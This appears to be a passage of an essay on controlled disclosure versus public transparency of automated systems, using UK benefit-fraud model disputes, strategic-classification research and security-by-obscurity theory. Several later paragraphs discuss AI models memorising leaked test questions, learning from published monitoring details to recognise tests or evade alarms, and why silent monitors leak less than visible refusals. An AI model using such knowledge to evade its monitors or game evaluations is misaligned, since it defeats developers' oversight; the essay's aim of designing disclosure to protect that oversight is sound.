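# Controlled disclosure and operational transparency: overseeing AI systems without teaching adversaries

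## What separates disclosure to an overseer from disclosure to everyone?

Organisations that use automated systems to make or guide decisions have information that outsiders want, such as which rules apply, what data went in, and how the system performed in testing. Controlled disclosure means giving such information to named recipients, under conditions on who may see it, where, and what they may repeat. Operational transparency means making a system's working rules visible to the people it acts on or to the public. Operators often resist either because they fear it will teach adversaries, meaning anyone who would use the information to defeat or copy the system. An adversary could be a fraudster, a hacker, a rival company, or an AI model trying to get around its own oversight.

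Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has had this argument for years. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment, and the department made 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the department has used a machine-learning model since May 2022 to flag requests that look fraudulent. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, outlines how the model works. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-scoring requests, mixed with a control group, go to a member of staff, who decides whether to pay without seeing the score or knowing that the model sent the case. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer from October,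 the department denied using AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the public record, which says the model selects requests for a check before payment.

The department discloses little about how it selects them. Its record mentions "claim characteristics", but it withholds the entries on architecture, training data and even scale of use under the crime-prevention exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. In 2022, Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch asked for the data protection impact assessments of its fraud models, in which the department assesses the risks to people's data and rights. He received redacted copies. The ICO (2024), the office of the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, upheld the refusal to release more, and the First-tier Tribunal dismissed his appeal in March 2026 in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner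 & Anor* (2026). The question still matters because the department is now testing another model to choose Universal Credit claims for review, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports.

If the department had answered in full, a regulator would have checked the model against the law and announced whether it passed. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, has done roughly this. Its staff had heard that the model might disadvantage certain nationalities, so they met the department, went on site and saw classified information. The IMA's report, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), states that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that the IMA could describe its evidence only at a high level.

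A claimant would want to know why officials had picked their case, and whether to challenge it. After repeated investigations of its members, the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People asked which factors a DWP fraud algorithm used, and the Law Gazette reports that the department disclosed none. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the legal campaign group Foxglove, describes a legal challenge that did get the department to explain its procedure. The challenge revealed that caseworkers do not see the risk score and receive a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases. Foxglove concluded that, to the best of its knowledge, the algorithm was not causing the unfair targeting of disabled people.

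Journalists look for patterns and publish them. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an 11-page internal analysis from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* then reported statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had redacted the details of how these characteristics affected detection, arguing, according to Tech Monitor, that fraudsters could use such findings to manipulate the system.

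A fraudster would read the answer to learn what triggers the system. If it showed, say, that a newly opened bank account raised the score, a gang would open its accounts well before claiming. The department told Parliament, in a reply reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, that the details contain "information that fraudulent actors could use to defraud the benefit system". But it gave the tribunal little open evidence that anyone had used such information for fraud. It produced press reports of two prosecutions, one of a gang that falsely claimed £53.9 million by repeatedly sending in fake documents until a claim went through. The tribunal noted that neither report suggested the criminals had used DWP data or any knowledge of how the department processed it.

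All four would read the same pages, because freedom of information law treats a release as a release to the world and does not let the authority attach conditions to it.

### Audit and operational transparency

Eli Talbert's June 2026 essay for The Regulatory Review, *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*, distinguishes "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to a system's design, training data and outcomes, from "operational transparency", which exposes the decision criteria to the consumers, users and others whom the system evaluates. He argues that regulation uses one word for both, though their effects differ. Audit transparency lets regulators catch institutions evading the rules, while operational transparency lets people satisfy the criteria without having the quality those criteria stand for. His main example is credit scoring, where an industry grew up to raise people's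 scores without making them more creditworthy. This is gaming, which means changing what a system measures to win an undeserved outcome without changing the underlying facts. Where gaming is a serious risk, Talbert would disclose a system's workings to regulators but not to the public, subject to conditions he spells out.

Talbert is a senior data scientist for US Special Operations Command, part of the Department of Defense, and writes in a personal capacity. He does not want the public told nothing. People should learn that an algorithm played a part in their case and what general categories of information it used, and they should have a way to seek redress. He also concedes that withholding the detail makes a decision harder to challenge. (Management writers use "operational transparency" for something else, namely letting customers watch the work behind a service, as a restaurant does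 with an open kitchen.)

A similar split appears in proposals for frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) addresses models that a company uses internally and may never release. It recommends "targeted transparency", meaning that critical information goes to chosen recipients. By the time internal use begins, an oversight board would tell cleared staff, and in some cases a government agency, what a model can do, who may use it and under what restrictions. The public would get a high-level outline at most, partly to avoid feeding a race between companies. Fung and colleagues had earlier used the phrase in nearly the opposite sense, for disclosures to the public, in a study of 18 policies cited in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026).

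### Recipient, content, timing and repetition

Disclosures vary in who receives the material, what it contains, when it is released, and what the recipient may repeat. Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) that any disclosure regime involves choices about what to reveal, when, to whom and on what legal grounds. They object to the yes-or-no framing common in debates about algorithms. Talbert likewise asks who receives a disclosure, under what access conditions and at what stage of enforcement.

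Disclosure can go to one judge reading in private, to anyone with an internet connection, or to recipients in between. Cofone and Strandburg list independent auditors, expert agencies and the parties to a lawsuit among these intermediate recipients, and they suggest that unions or public interest groups could act as trusted representatives. Parliamentary committees are another example. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that a letter to MPs gave the public its first figures on what the advances model achieves, which showed that it had directly saved under £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected.

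A controlled disclosure can become public after a delay. The DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), on the same model's effectiveness, is dated 10 July, and the Public Accounts Committee published it on 3 September, so the committee had it almost eight weeks before the public did. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues recommend a similar but planned delay for AI companies, which could tell auditors and regulators how an internal model relates to the public ones before telling everyone else. Cofone and Strandburg describe a phased version, in which finer detail is released only if the early disclosures look questionable.

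Disclosure to an overseer can also come with limits on what recipients may pass on. Hurfurt's own case shows how tight those limits can be. The panel held part of the hearing in private, with lawyers for the department and the Commissioner but without Hurfurt. He received an approved summary and had to argue by inference about passages he had never seen. The tribunal undertook to destroy its copies 35 days after issuing the decision, unless someone applied to keep them. Companies and courts similarly use non-disclosure agreements and protective orders to bind readers to confidentiality.

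### What there is to disclose

"The algorithm" can mean several different things, and a request for one of them may raise no worry that attaches to another.

Model parameters, also called weights, are numbers set during training that determine a model's outputs. In a simple fraud model, one parameter might set how much a newly opened bank account adds to the risk score. Source code is the written instructions that run the system, such as the lines that send a claimant's details to the advances model and receive a probability. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* criticizes the department for not revealing even its coding languages.

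Decision criteria are the factors and cut-offs that determine how a person is treated. The Home Office uses a triage model to help choose which marriages between British and foreign nationals to investigate as possible shams. When asked for the model's risk factors, it released some and withheld others, citing what the Law Gazette quotes as a "gaming risk". In *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024), the Upper Tribunal rejected the argument that the lower tribunal had decided the matter on too little evidence.

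Test results show how well a system performs, and for whom. In July 2025 the DWP published figures of the kind it had earlier blacked out. Its *Universal Credit Advances Model* fairness assessment (2025) found that the model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. It also found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff rejected the referred requests of both groups at equivalent rates. The department took this mismatch, and a similar one for some age groups, as a reason to retrain the model. The IMA's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor can still be true, because other details of a claim may vary with nationality. An overseer would need the test results to detect the disparity and the criteria to explain it.

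Governance records show who approved a system, which risks they considered, and who supervises it now. The impact assessments that Hurfurt wanted are an example, but the department said they also set out the data attributes and techniques in use, so the request became a dispute about decision criteria as well.

### The fear as an argument

The case for secrecy usually arrives as a single worry, that openness helps the wrong people. Laid out in steps, it has three premises:

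1. What an operator discloses will reach adversaries.
2. Adversaries can use it to defeat or copy the system.
3. The harm they do will exceed what the public gains in accountability.

If all of them hold, the operator should keep the material secret. Cofone and Strandburg observe that decision-makers who make this argument tend to assume the audience is the people being evaluated, and that its defenders rarely explain why the harms of gaming should outweigh the benefits of disclosure. AI companies worry about different readers. Charnock and colleagues mention competitors who could learn a proprietary workflow, and misaligned models (models with goals their developers did not intend) that could use details of the safeguards to evade them.

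Under British information law, an authority that wants to withhold information must go through nearly the same steps. The premise about reach always holds, because any release is a release to everyone. For the premise about use, the authority must show a causal link between release and harm to the prevention or detection of crime, and a real and significant risk that the harm will occur. A tribunal weighs the public interests on each side only after the authority has shown both. Authorities can fail to show the causal link. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* reports that HMRC, the tax authority, refused to confirm or deny that it held information on its use of generative AI, and that a tribunal found no evidence linking confirmation alone to any rise in fraud.

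The DWP succeeded where HMRC had failed. The tribunal gave no significant weight to the department's own opinion and relied partly on common sense, reasoning that a thief prefers a street without cameras. It also accepted that criminals could piece together fragments that look harmless individually. In weighing the public interests, it acknowledged Hurfurt's concern about bias but found that releasing the redacted text would add little to public understanding of AI or bias, because most of it dealt with neither. It considered the Information Commissioner and the National Audit Office the proper check on how the department handles data, so controlled disclosure to them counted as a reason to refuse disclosure to the public.

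Each of the usual replies to the fear addresses a particular premise. Access control, a rule or technical barrier that determines who may see material, where, and in what form, addresses the premise that disclosure reaches adversaries. Because few people see the material, it can be disclosed in full. The IMA's site visit worked this way, and so do the US Census Bureau's research centres, which Talbert offers as a model.

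Redacting a document means accepting that adversaries will read it and removing the passages that would help them. Choosing those passages is difficult. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI systems, recommends publishing a system's design, evaluation methods and governance, but sharing filter thresholds and recipes for bypassing safeguards only through trusted channels.

Process-focused review challenges the same premise about use, but by changing what the operator discloses. The reviewer asks how people built, tested, approved and supervised the system, and does not ask for its internal numbers. Foxglove's claimants, for example, learned what caseworkers see and who makes the decision, but a fraudster could not learn from this which detail of a claim to alter.

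The harm from disclosure can outweigh the gain in accountability. Each measure on this list is meant to reduce that harm, but each also changes how much the public can find out, so an operator who adopts one still has to weigh the remaining harm against the remaining accountability.

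## What can an adversary learn from disclosure, and when does it do harm?

The second premise of the fear is that adversaries can use what an operator discloses. A benefit claimant, a smuggler, a hacker, a rival company and an AI model might each gain something from reading about a system, but they need different information, and a document that helps one may be useless to the others.

### Five kinds of adversarial learning

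Adversarial learning here means an adversary's learning from disclosure how to defeat or copy a system. (Engineers use a similar phrase for a technique of training models, which is a separate matter.)

Someone who wants to game a score needs to know which features count and roughly how they combine. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, distinguish this information from facts that do not help with gaming, such as the outcome variable, which is the quantity the system predicts. For example, a parole algorithm might predict rearrest as a stand-in for violent crime. Disclosing this lets the public debate whether rearrest is a fair substitute, without giving prisoners anything they can change. The sources of the training data are usually safe to reveal too, as are traits that people cannot alter, such as height. A list of features helps a little, but without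 the weights an applicant cannot tell which changes are worth making. Banks and credit bureaus already disclose the features they use and keep the exact weights secret.

Someone evading detection wants the system not to notice them, so the useful facts are where and when checks happen and what triggers them. If the police announce the location of a drink-driving checkpoint, a drunk driver can take another road. Knowing how many drivers the police caught last year would not help the driver do this. Cofone and Strandburg point out that evasion rarely arises where people apply for something and want to be assessed, or where a system uses data that people generate all day without thinking about it. Even a known trigger can be hard to avoid, because the habit that gives a smuggler away may also be what makes smuggling profitable.

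Source code and reports of unrepaired weaknesses are the most useful disclosures to an attacker who wants to break a system or get inside it. Model parameters let the attacker experiment on a private copy without anyone noticing. Error rates by age group, or the name of the official who approved the system, are of almost no use. Operators can often repair a flaw once they know of it. Cryptographers go further and follow Kerckhoffs' principle, designing systems to stay secure when everything except the key is public. Others publish most of a system and hold back a part. The discussion site Reddit opened its code to the public but kept one piece secret so that spam programs could not use it to attack the site's voting, according to a 2014 paper by Sandvig and colleagues that Cofone and Strandburg quote.

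A rival that wants to copy an AI model's capability needs the parts that cost the most to produce, above all the parameters, which would let it run the model without training it. Training data and detailed methods would save it part of the expense, while test scores show that a capability exists but not how to build it. In their 2026 article on decision systems, Cofone and Strandburg argue that copying matters mainly for accurate systems, since an inaccurate one contains little worth taking. It also matters less when a government builds its own system or commissions a custom one, because the public has already paid for the work. They accept that commercial developers may need some protection, but only within limits. Trade secret law rests on the expectation that competitors will eventually reverse-engineer an ordinary product, but they cannot do this with a scoring system that its owner uses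 in private.

An AI model can learn from disclosure without anyone intending it. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text, which may include questions from the model's own tests or accounts of how staff monitor it. A model trained on the questions and answers can score well from memory, so the test overstates its ability. A description of monitoring might do more damage, if it taught a model to recognise a test or to avoid whatever raises an alarm. A developer could redact the exact wording of tests and the details of alarms to keep them out of training data, and still publish the rest, such as overall scores and the names of reviewers, which carry little risk.

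Test material does leak. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had one of its own Claude models review a draft of its August 2026 risk report, with access to internal documents and messages. The review noted that some evaluations had leaked into training data and that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The mechanism was the company's own, so restricting what outsiders may read would not have fixed it. Because the incident concerns tests, it provides little evidence about whether models learn to evade monitoring from published accounts of it.

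### Talbert's three conditions

Most of the argument about disclosure concerns gaming. Talbert's essay in The Regulatory Review says it is risky to show people how a system judges them when three conditions hold together: they have much to gain from beating the system, they have the skill to work out which inputs change its decisions, and what the system measures differs from what the institution wants to know. He says credit scoring and search ranking meet all three, but offers no data on either.

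Credit scoring clearly meets the first condition, since a good score brings loans. Borrowers have also shown some capacity to infer the rules. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a German project that collected samples from the public to reconstruct the secret algorithm of SCHUFA, the country's credit-scoring company. Whether a gap exists depends on what the borrower does. Ghalme and colleagues say that holding several credit cards can improve a score without affecting the borrower's chance of repaying. But a borrower who learns that prompt payment counts, and starts paying on time, has probably become a better risk. Cofone and Strandburg do not consider that gaming, even if the borrower did it only for the score.

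Search ranking fits better. A higher position brings visitors, and a website owner can change a page and see how its ranking changes. The gap exists because the search engine cannot directly measure whether a page is informative and has to rely on signals that owners can imitate.

In both examples, however, the operator kept its rule secret. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) note in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* that Fair Isaac, the company behind the best-known American credit score, does not disclose its exact formula, and that Google keeps changing its secret ranking algorithm to stop people gaming it. People gamed both anyway, using general guidance and what they could observe.

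This creates a difficulty for the second condition, because disclosure makes the most difference to people who could not have inferred the rule themselves. To justify secrecy, an operator would have to show that disclosure would increase gaming, but Talbert's conditions mostly identify where gaming will happen anyway. He answers that a visible rule removes the guesswork, so people can then adapt faster than the institution can change its algorithm. That may often be true, but institutions sometimes keep up. Cofone and Strandburg cite a study in which Uber drivers organised online to game the company's system, and Uber identified some of the loopholes and kept closing them.

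### Why gaming may be rarer than operators claim

Cofone and Strandburg think that operators exaggerate the danger. A disclosure can seriously increase gaming, they argue, only if four things are true at once:

1. The system relies on an imperfect proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns characteristics that people can change.
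3. Changing them costs less than the better decision is worth.
4. The change improves the measurement without making the person more deserving.

Their 2019 article examines where people could game a decision process. A parole system might turn a database entry into a number of arrests, combine that number with other features to predict rearrest, and treat the prediction as a measure of how likely the prisoner is to commit a violent crime. Each step substitutes one thing for another. Prisoners cannot change the last substitution, which the decision-maker chooses, and they can rarely alter the database, which somebody else keeps. They would therefore have to change the behaviour that the features record. Getting a steady job might win parole, but it would probably also lower the real risk. A model that combines dozens of features is also harder to game, since it may not respond much to a change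 in one, and people would have to work out which several to change together.

The DWP's model for benefit advances shows how this test is useful and where it is weak. Suppose again that a newly opened bank account raised the risk score. A gang could easily open its accounts early without making its claims any more honest, so all four conditions would hold. A claimant's age would fail the second condition if claimants are who they say they are, but a gang that invents identities can choose their ages. Cofone and Strandburg consider false inputs a minor problem because decision-makers can check data against independent sources, but benefit fraud may consist entirely of defeating that check. They also acknowledge research by Estornell and colleagues which found that some people misrepresent supposedly fixed traits to exploit algorithms designed to be fair.

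The 2026 article adds a test based on how often a system makes mistakes. A very accurate proxy is usually difficult to game, because whatever makes it accurate also makes it hard to fake. If a charity hires only people who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, it can publish the rule and few impostors will bother. Many more would complete a single ten-hour stint, but that would be weak evidence of commitment even if the rule were secret. The exception is a proxy that is accurate by accident. If only gang members use a certain hideout, entering it identifies them almost perfectly, until they learn that the police are watching and meet somewhere else.

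Cofone and Strandburg argue that gaming hardly matters for very inaccurate systems, because someone who beats the algorithm may as easily be correcting an error as gaining something undeserved. The hard cases are moderately accurate systems, and they concede that a secret, gameable proxy is sometimes the best society can get. The DWP's model, which is about three times as effective as random selection, is probably one of these hard cases.

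Even then, they would publish an "error profile" showing how often the system wrongly favours or penalises people, overall and in each group. They see no legitimate concern that people could use these figures to game the system, and think the figures can expose operators who use secrecy to hide poor decisions. The DWP once disagreed and blacked out such figures, but it later began publishing them. Its worry about gaming makes most sense if fraudsters can choose an identity, because a real claimant of 30 gains nothing from learning that the model flags fewer people of 50.

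There is little evidence either way on how often disclosure leads to gaming. Cofone and Strandburg point to Canadian banks, which have had open criteria for mortgage risk since 2008. They say no gaming has appeared because income, employment and liquid assets are too hard to manipulate. But they observe only one market and do not measure how applicants behaved before and after disclosure.

### Strategic classification

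Computer scientists have turned the dispute into a mathematical game. In strategic classification, which Hardt and colleagues formalised in 2016, an institution first chooses a decision rule, and the people it judges then decide whether to change their features in order to pass. The model has three parts, as Ghalme and colleagues set it out:

- A decision rule *f* takes a person's features *x* and returns acceptance or rejection.
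- A cost function *c*(*x*, *u*) gives the price of changing one's features from *x* to *u*.
- A person's best response is the *u* that makes *f*(*u*) − *c*(*x*, *u*) as large as possible, or in words, the value of the decision minus the cost of getting it.

People who already pass don't change their features, and neither do people who would lose more than they gain by changing them. The institution looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes after everyone has responded to it.

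Suppose a college admits applicants by a test. Their natural scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those at 60 or above deserve a place. Coaching in exam tricks can raise an applicant's score without adding to their knowledge. If a place is worth 1 and each extra point costs 0.1, nobody will pay for more than 10 points.

When everyone knows the rule and the threshold is 60, applicants between 50 and 60 pay for coaching to gain the points they lack, so 10% of all applicants get in without deserving it. The college can anticipate this and raise the threshold to 70. An applicant at 59 can now reach only 69 and gives up, while those between 60 and 70 pay for coaching and pass. The college makes no mistakes, but a tenth of its applicants have to buy an average of five points each to get places they already deserved.

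The table also includes cases where only a random half of applicants know the rule, or none do. Applicants who do not know the rule take the test without coaching.

| Who knows the rule | Threshold | Wrongly admitted | Wrongly rejected | Deserving, but must game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone | 70 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| A random half | 60 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| A random half | 70 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
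| Nobody | 60 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody | 70 | 0% | 10% | 0% |

When half of the applicants know the rule, a compromise between thresholds of 60 and 70 does not help. The college misjudges 5% of applicants at any threshold in that range, because each extra point excludes as many deserving uninformed applicants as undeserving informed ones. If a share *p* of applicants know the rule, the lowest error rate the college can achieve is 10% times the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. This minimum is highest when half of the applicants know the rule, and zero when all or none do.

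Perfect secrecy is therefore the best policy in this example, since the college makes no mistakes and nobody wastes money on coaching. But if half the applicants learn the secret rule, the college selects less accurately than it would with a published rule and a higher threshold, and applicants with the right contacts gain an advantage.

### When people know part of the rule

Ghalme and colleagues studied an institution that changes its rule to counter gaming, as the college did by moving to 70, and then hides the rule. People estimate the rule from a sample of other people's features and results, and act on that estimate. The "price of opacity" is the error rate when the rule is hidden minus the error rate if the institution had published the same rule. In the table's last row, the difference is 10 percentage points, because applicants who deserve a place and could have reached 70 never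 try.

Small errors in estimating a hidden rule can have large effects. Suppose the real threshold is 70 and every applicant believes it is 69. The two rules disagree only about the 1% of applicants who score between 69 and 70. Yet everyone between 60 and 69 pays for coaching up to 69 and stops there, so the college rejects all the deserving applicants below 70, who make up 10% of the total. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever the share of people who fail but would have passed had the institution disclosed its rule exceeds twice the error rate of the published rule.

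They then simulated gaming on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, using six features that a borrower might change, such as the number of credit enquiries. Hiding the rule reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each borrower had seen few other cases, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. With few observations, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the creditworthy borrowers it would have approved if they had known it. The researchers also let borrowers learn from their contacts in the site's social network. One borrower would have got a loan on her true details, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she changed her details and was refused.

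The researchers simulated gaming on real loan requests and judged creditworthiness by the site's own risk grades, not by who repaid. Their comparison also assumes that the institution prepares for fully informed applicants and then keeps them uninformed. On the same data, a simple rule that made no allowance for gaming was right 84% of the time when nobody gamed, and the hardened rule was nearly as accurate when every applicant knew the rule. An institution that could count on secrecy would lose little accuracy by using the simple rule. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which hiding the hardened rule improved accuracy, and they showed that an institution able to predict what people will believe can allow for those beliefs.

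Wang and colleagues question whether adaptation is always wasteful. They analyse a mathematical model, without experiments, in which an employer wants talented staff but cannot see talent directly. The employer can see education, which makes anyone more productive and is easier for talented people to acquire. It also uses a trait that only tends to accompany talent and takes almost no effort to fake (their example is wearing glasses). Nobody fakes the trait while the employer keeps it secret, but once the employer reveals it, everybody does and it no longer predicts talent.

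The employer can still benefit from disclosure. Talented applicants who had relied on the trait now have to distinguish themselves by education. If education costs them much less than it costs others, only they acquire it, and the employer can identify them. If it costs them only slightly less, both groups acquire it and the employer hires from both, but it may still gain because its new staff are better educated. Disclosure can even be worthwhile precisely when the secret trait was a good predictor, because talented people then had little reason to study. Applicants bear the cost of the extra education, and in most cases where the employer prefers disclosure, they would prefer secrecy.

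These results require a feature, such as education, that improves the people who invest in it. Fraud detection may have no such feature, because a false claim stays false even when the claimant meets more criteria.

A later paper, *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), considers partial disclosure, in which an institution publishes a set of possible rules that includes the real one. A lender does this when it lists factors it ignores. One of the paper's examples can be adapted to the college. The real threshold is 61, but applicants think there is a 90% chance it is 59 and a 10% chance it is 61, and the college says only that it is one of the two. Someone at 55 buys four points to reach 59. Two more would cost 0.2 but add only 0.1 to their apparent chance of a place, so they stop there and fail. Someone at 60.5 needs only half a point, at a cost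 of 0.05, to be certain of passing, so they buy it and get in. With this disclosure, the college admits everyone who deserves a place and nobody else.

In the original version, the best published threshold judged only 55% of people correctly, because the threshold needed to be higher than the scale allowed. Vagueness raised this to 100% by letting unqualified people make an effort based on a belief that the institution knew was wrong, which a public body might find hard to defend. The institution also has to know what people believe, and for some patterns of belief there is probably no efficient way to find the best partial disclosure.

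Cohen and colleagues also show that the right policy depends on which mistakes matter more. In their test-score model, if the threshold stays fixed, publishing it exactly always minimises wrongful rejections, while revealing nothing never causes more wrongful admissions than publishing does. So an office that mainly fears refusing people in need has a reason to disclose, but a fraud investigator may not.

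Secrecy and vagueness are both less effective when people share what they observe. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, find that hiding a fixed rule can work best while people act alone, but loses its advantage once they pool a few observations. They suggest publishing a set of rules with the odds of each, and drawing one at random for each decision. Applicants then cannot learn which rule they will face, however long they study past results. The best mixture never does worse than the best single rule, because a mixture can put all its weight on one rule. In one example, it cuts the error rate from 61% to 50% because people who could game either of two rules cannot game both. On three real datasets, mixtures of two decision trees beat the best single tree when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. However, two identical applicants can receive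 different decisions, and the rejected one may not accept chance as a reason.

### Where the models stop applying

The college could cope with disclosure because coaching could add only a limited number of points and the scale left room to raise the threshold above 60. If coaching could add 40 points, the college would have to set the threshold at 100, and every deserving applicant would need coaching, for 20 points on average. If it could add 50, even a threshold of 100 would let in everyone who started at 50 or above, so 10% of applicants would get in wrongly. If it could add 100, anyone could reach any score and the college would learn nothing from the test. The trait in Wang and colleagues' model also becomes uninformative once the employer reveals it. Cofone and Strandburg compare such signals to an employee's promise to work hard if promoted, which everybody can make because it takes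 no effort. When evasion is this easy and has no upper limit, a published rule won't work at any threshold, and the operator has to keep the signal secret or find one that is harder to fake.

The basic model also assumes that the institution knows how much effort or money gaming takes, that this is the same for everyone, and that each person gets one decision. These assumptions fit organised fraud poorly. The gang in the DWP's tribunal evidence kept submitting fake documents until a claim succeeded, so it lost little from a refusal and may have learned something from it. Against an adversary like that, keeping the rule secret gives less protection with every attempt.

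These models do not cover most other kinds of adversarial learning. Raising a threshold does not repair a software flaw, and a company that copies an AI model is not trying to pass its test. An AI model that has absorbed its test questions does not weigh the effort of doing so, so its developer cannot deter it by making gaming harder. The developer has to write new questions and keep them out of the training data.

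## Does keeping a system secret make it safer?

The tribunal in Jake Hurfurt's case thought it common sense that criminals benefit from knowing how a system works. Security by obscurity goes further by making attackers' ignorance the system's main protection. Cipher designers have distrusted this approach since the 19th century.

In *La Cryptographie Militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs' principle, is that the cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key is short, and its users can replace it if they fear somebody has seen it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later restated the principle as "the enemy knows the system being used", and modern cryptography works on this assumption. Anyone can read how AES, a standard cipher used across the internet,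 scrambles a message, but they still need the key to unscramble it.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, bring this tradition to the debate about AI. They first concede that hiding a system's design can help if the team has already built in the best protection available, because attackers then have to work out the design first.

Secrecy becomes a problem when a team relies on it. Nobody knows how to build a flawless system, so a secret system has flaws too, and an attacker may find them without seeing its design. Those flaws are vulnerabilities even if nobody has described how to attack them. A team that trusts in secrecy may feel safe when it is not, and has little other protection if the secret gets out.

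Secrecy can also make systems less safe over time, because outsiders cannot examine a hidden system and report its weaknesses, and designers elsewhere cannot learn from its mistakes. Hall and colleagues say that decades of secrecy have tended to make systems weaker. They recommend that designers first assume attackers know everything about a system, and only then decide which details to withhold as an extra layer of protection.

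Their case rests more on professional experience than on measurement. They acknowledge that much of it lies in "folklore and institutional memory", with few written records. They also cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws this reveals.

### Swire's model

The military slogan "loose lips sink ships" seems to contradict the engineers' "no security through obscurity". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Swire (2004) tried to work out when each is right by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Rating each effect as high or low gives four cases, each shown here with an example.

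| Swire's name for the case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | The code of a popular program that attackers can already test at home |
| Military | High | Low | The sailing date of a troopship |
| Information sharing | High | High | An unrepaired flaw that many operators need to guard against |
| Public domain | Low | Low | A street map |

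Information sharing is the case for controlled disclosure, since defenders need the facts but a general release would arm attackers as well.

Swire then asked why so much of computer security falls under open source. His answer is that secrecy works best against a first attack. A pit hidden under leaves may catch the first intruder, but everyone behind him will walk round it. Hiding a defence therefore helps less when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. It helps more if the defender can change the defence between attacks. Attackers can probe firewalls, mass-market software and encryption repeatedly with little effort.

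A hidden defence quickly becomes less likely to stay secret as attackers repeat their probes. If each probe has a 1% chance of exposing it, the defence stays secret through a hundred probes 37% of the time, and through a thousand probes about one time in 23,000.

Some secrets hold up better because attackers learn nothing from their attempts. Swire used *L* for how much an attacker learns from each attack, and *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) cites surveillance as his example of a case where secrecy helps a great deal. A person who does not know that someone is listening gets no signal to change their behaviour.

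Critics found the model too simple in two ways. Aitel, who worked at the security company Immunity, rejected Swire's conclusion that there is no necessary difference between computer and physical security. He pointed out that people notice a stolen chair but may never learn that someone has hacked them. This matters to the model because a defender who has not noticed an attack has no reason to change the defence. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that Swire treated disclosure as all or nothing, although its supporters do not want to reveal everything. The table is more useful if an operator applies it to one piece of information at a time.

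### A public model and a laboratory model

A chatbot that anyone can query resembles Swire's firewall. An attacker can send it thousands of prompts, see which ones it refuses, and post a successful trick online for others to copy. Secrecy about the safeguards therefore loses its effect over time, and the developer should expect attackers to learn roughly where the limits are.

The developer has some advantages over the maker of an ordinary program. It runs the model on its own computers, where it can log prompts, close accounts and change a filter overnight. It loses these advantages once it publishes the parameters, because attackers can then run their own copies.

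The surveillance exception also applies to AI systems. When a filter refuses a request, the attacker learns that the request went too far. The attacker doesn't learn this if a monitor silently flags the conversation for staff, so a developer has a better reason to hide the monitor's triggers than to hide the rules behind visible refusals. The developer can still tell the public that it monitors conversations.

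A model kept inside a laboratory is closer to the military case. Few outsiders can probe it, and a thief who copies the parameters once doesn't need to try again, so stopping the first attack matters most. Publishing where the company stores the model and how staff access it would help thieves and do little for anyone else.

Weaknesses in how the same model is monitored call for different treatment. If nobody outside the company can test the model, only the company's staff can find its flaws. But the model may also be an adversary, and it gets far more chances than a burglar. It might meet the company's monitors in thousands of tasks, and if training rewarded it for evading them, it would in effect learn from its attempts. These weaknesses therefore belong under information sharing. The company should show them to qualified outsiders but keep the details out of the model's reach.

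### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers have a routine for information that helps both sides. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells those who can repair it, and the public learns of it later. It usually runs like this:

1. **Private report.** The finder describes the flaw to the developer, ideally with a program that demonstrates it.
2. **Checking.** The developer tries to reproduce the problem. At PHP, the programming language, Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that no report gets a verdict until a member of the team has read it and tried to do so.
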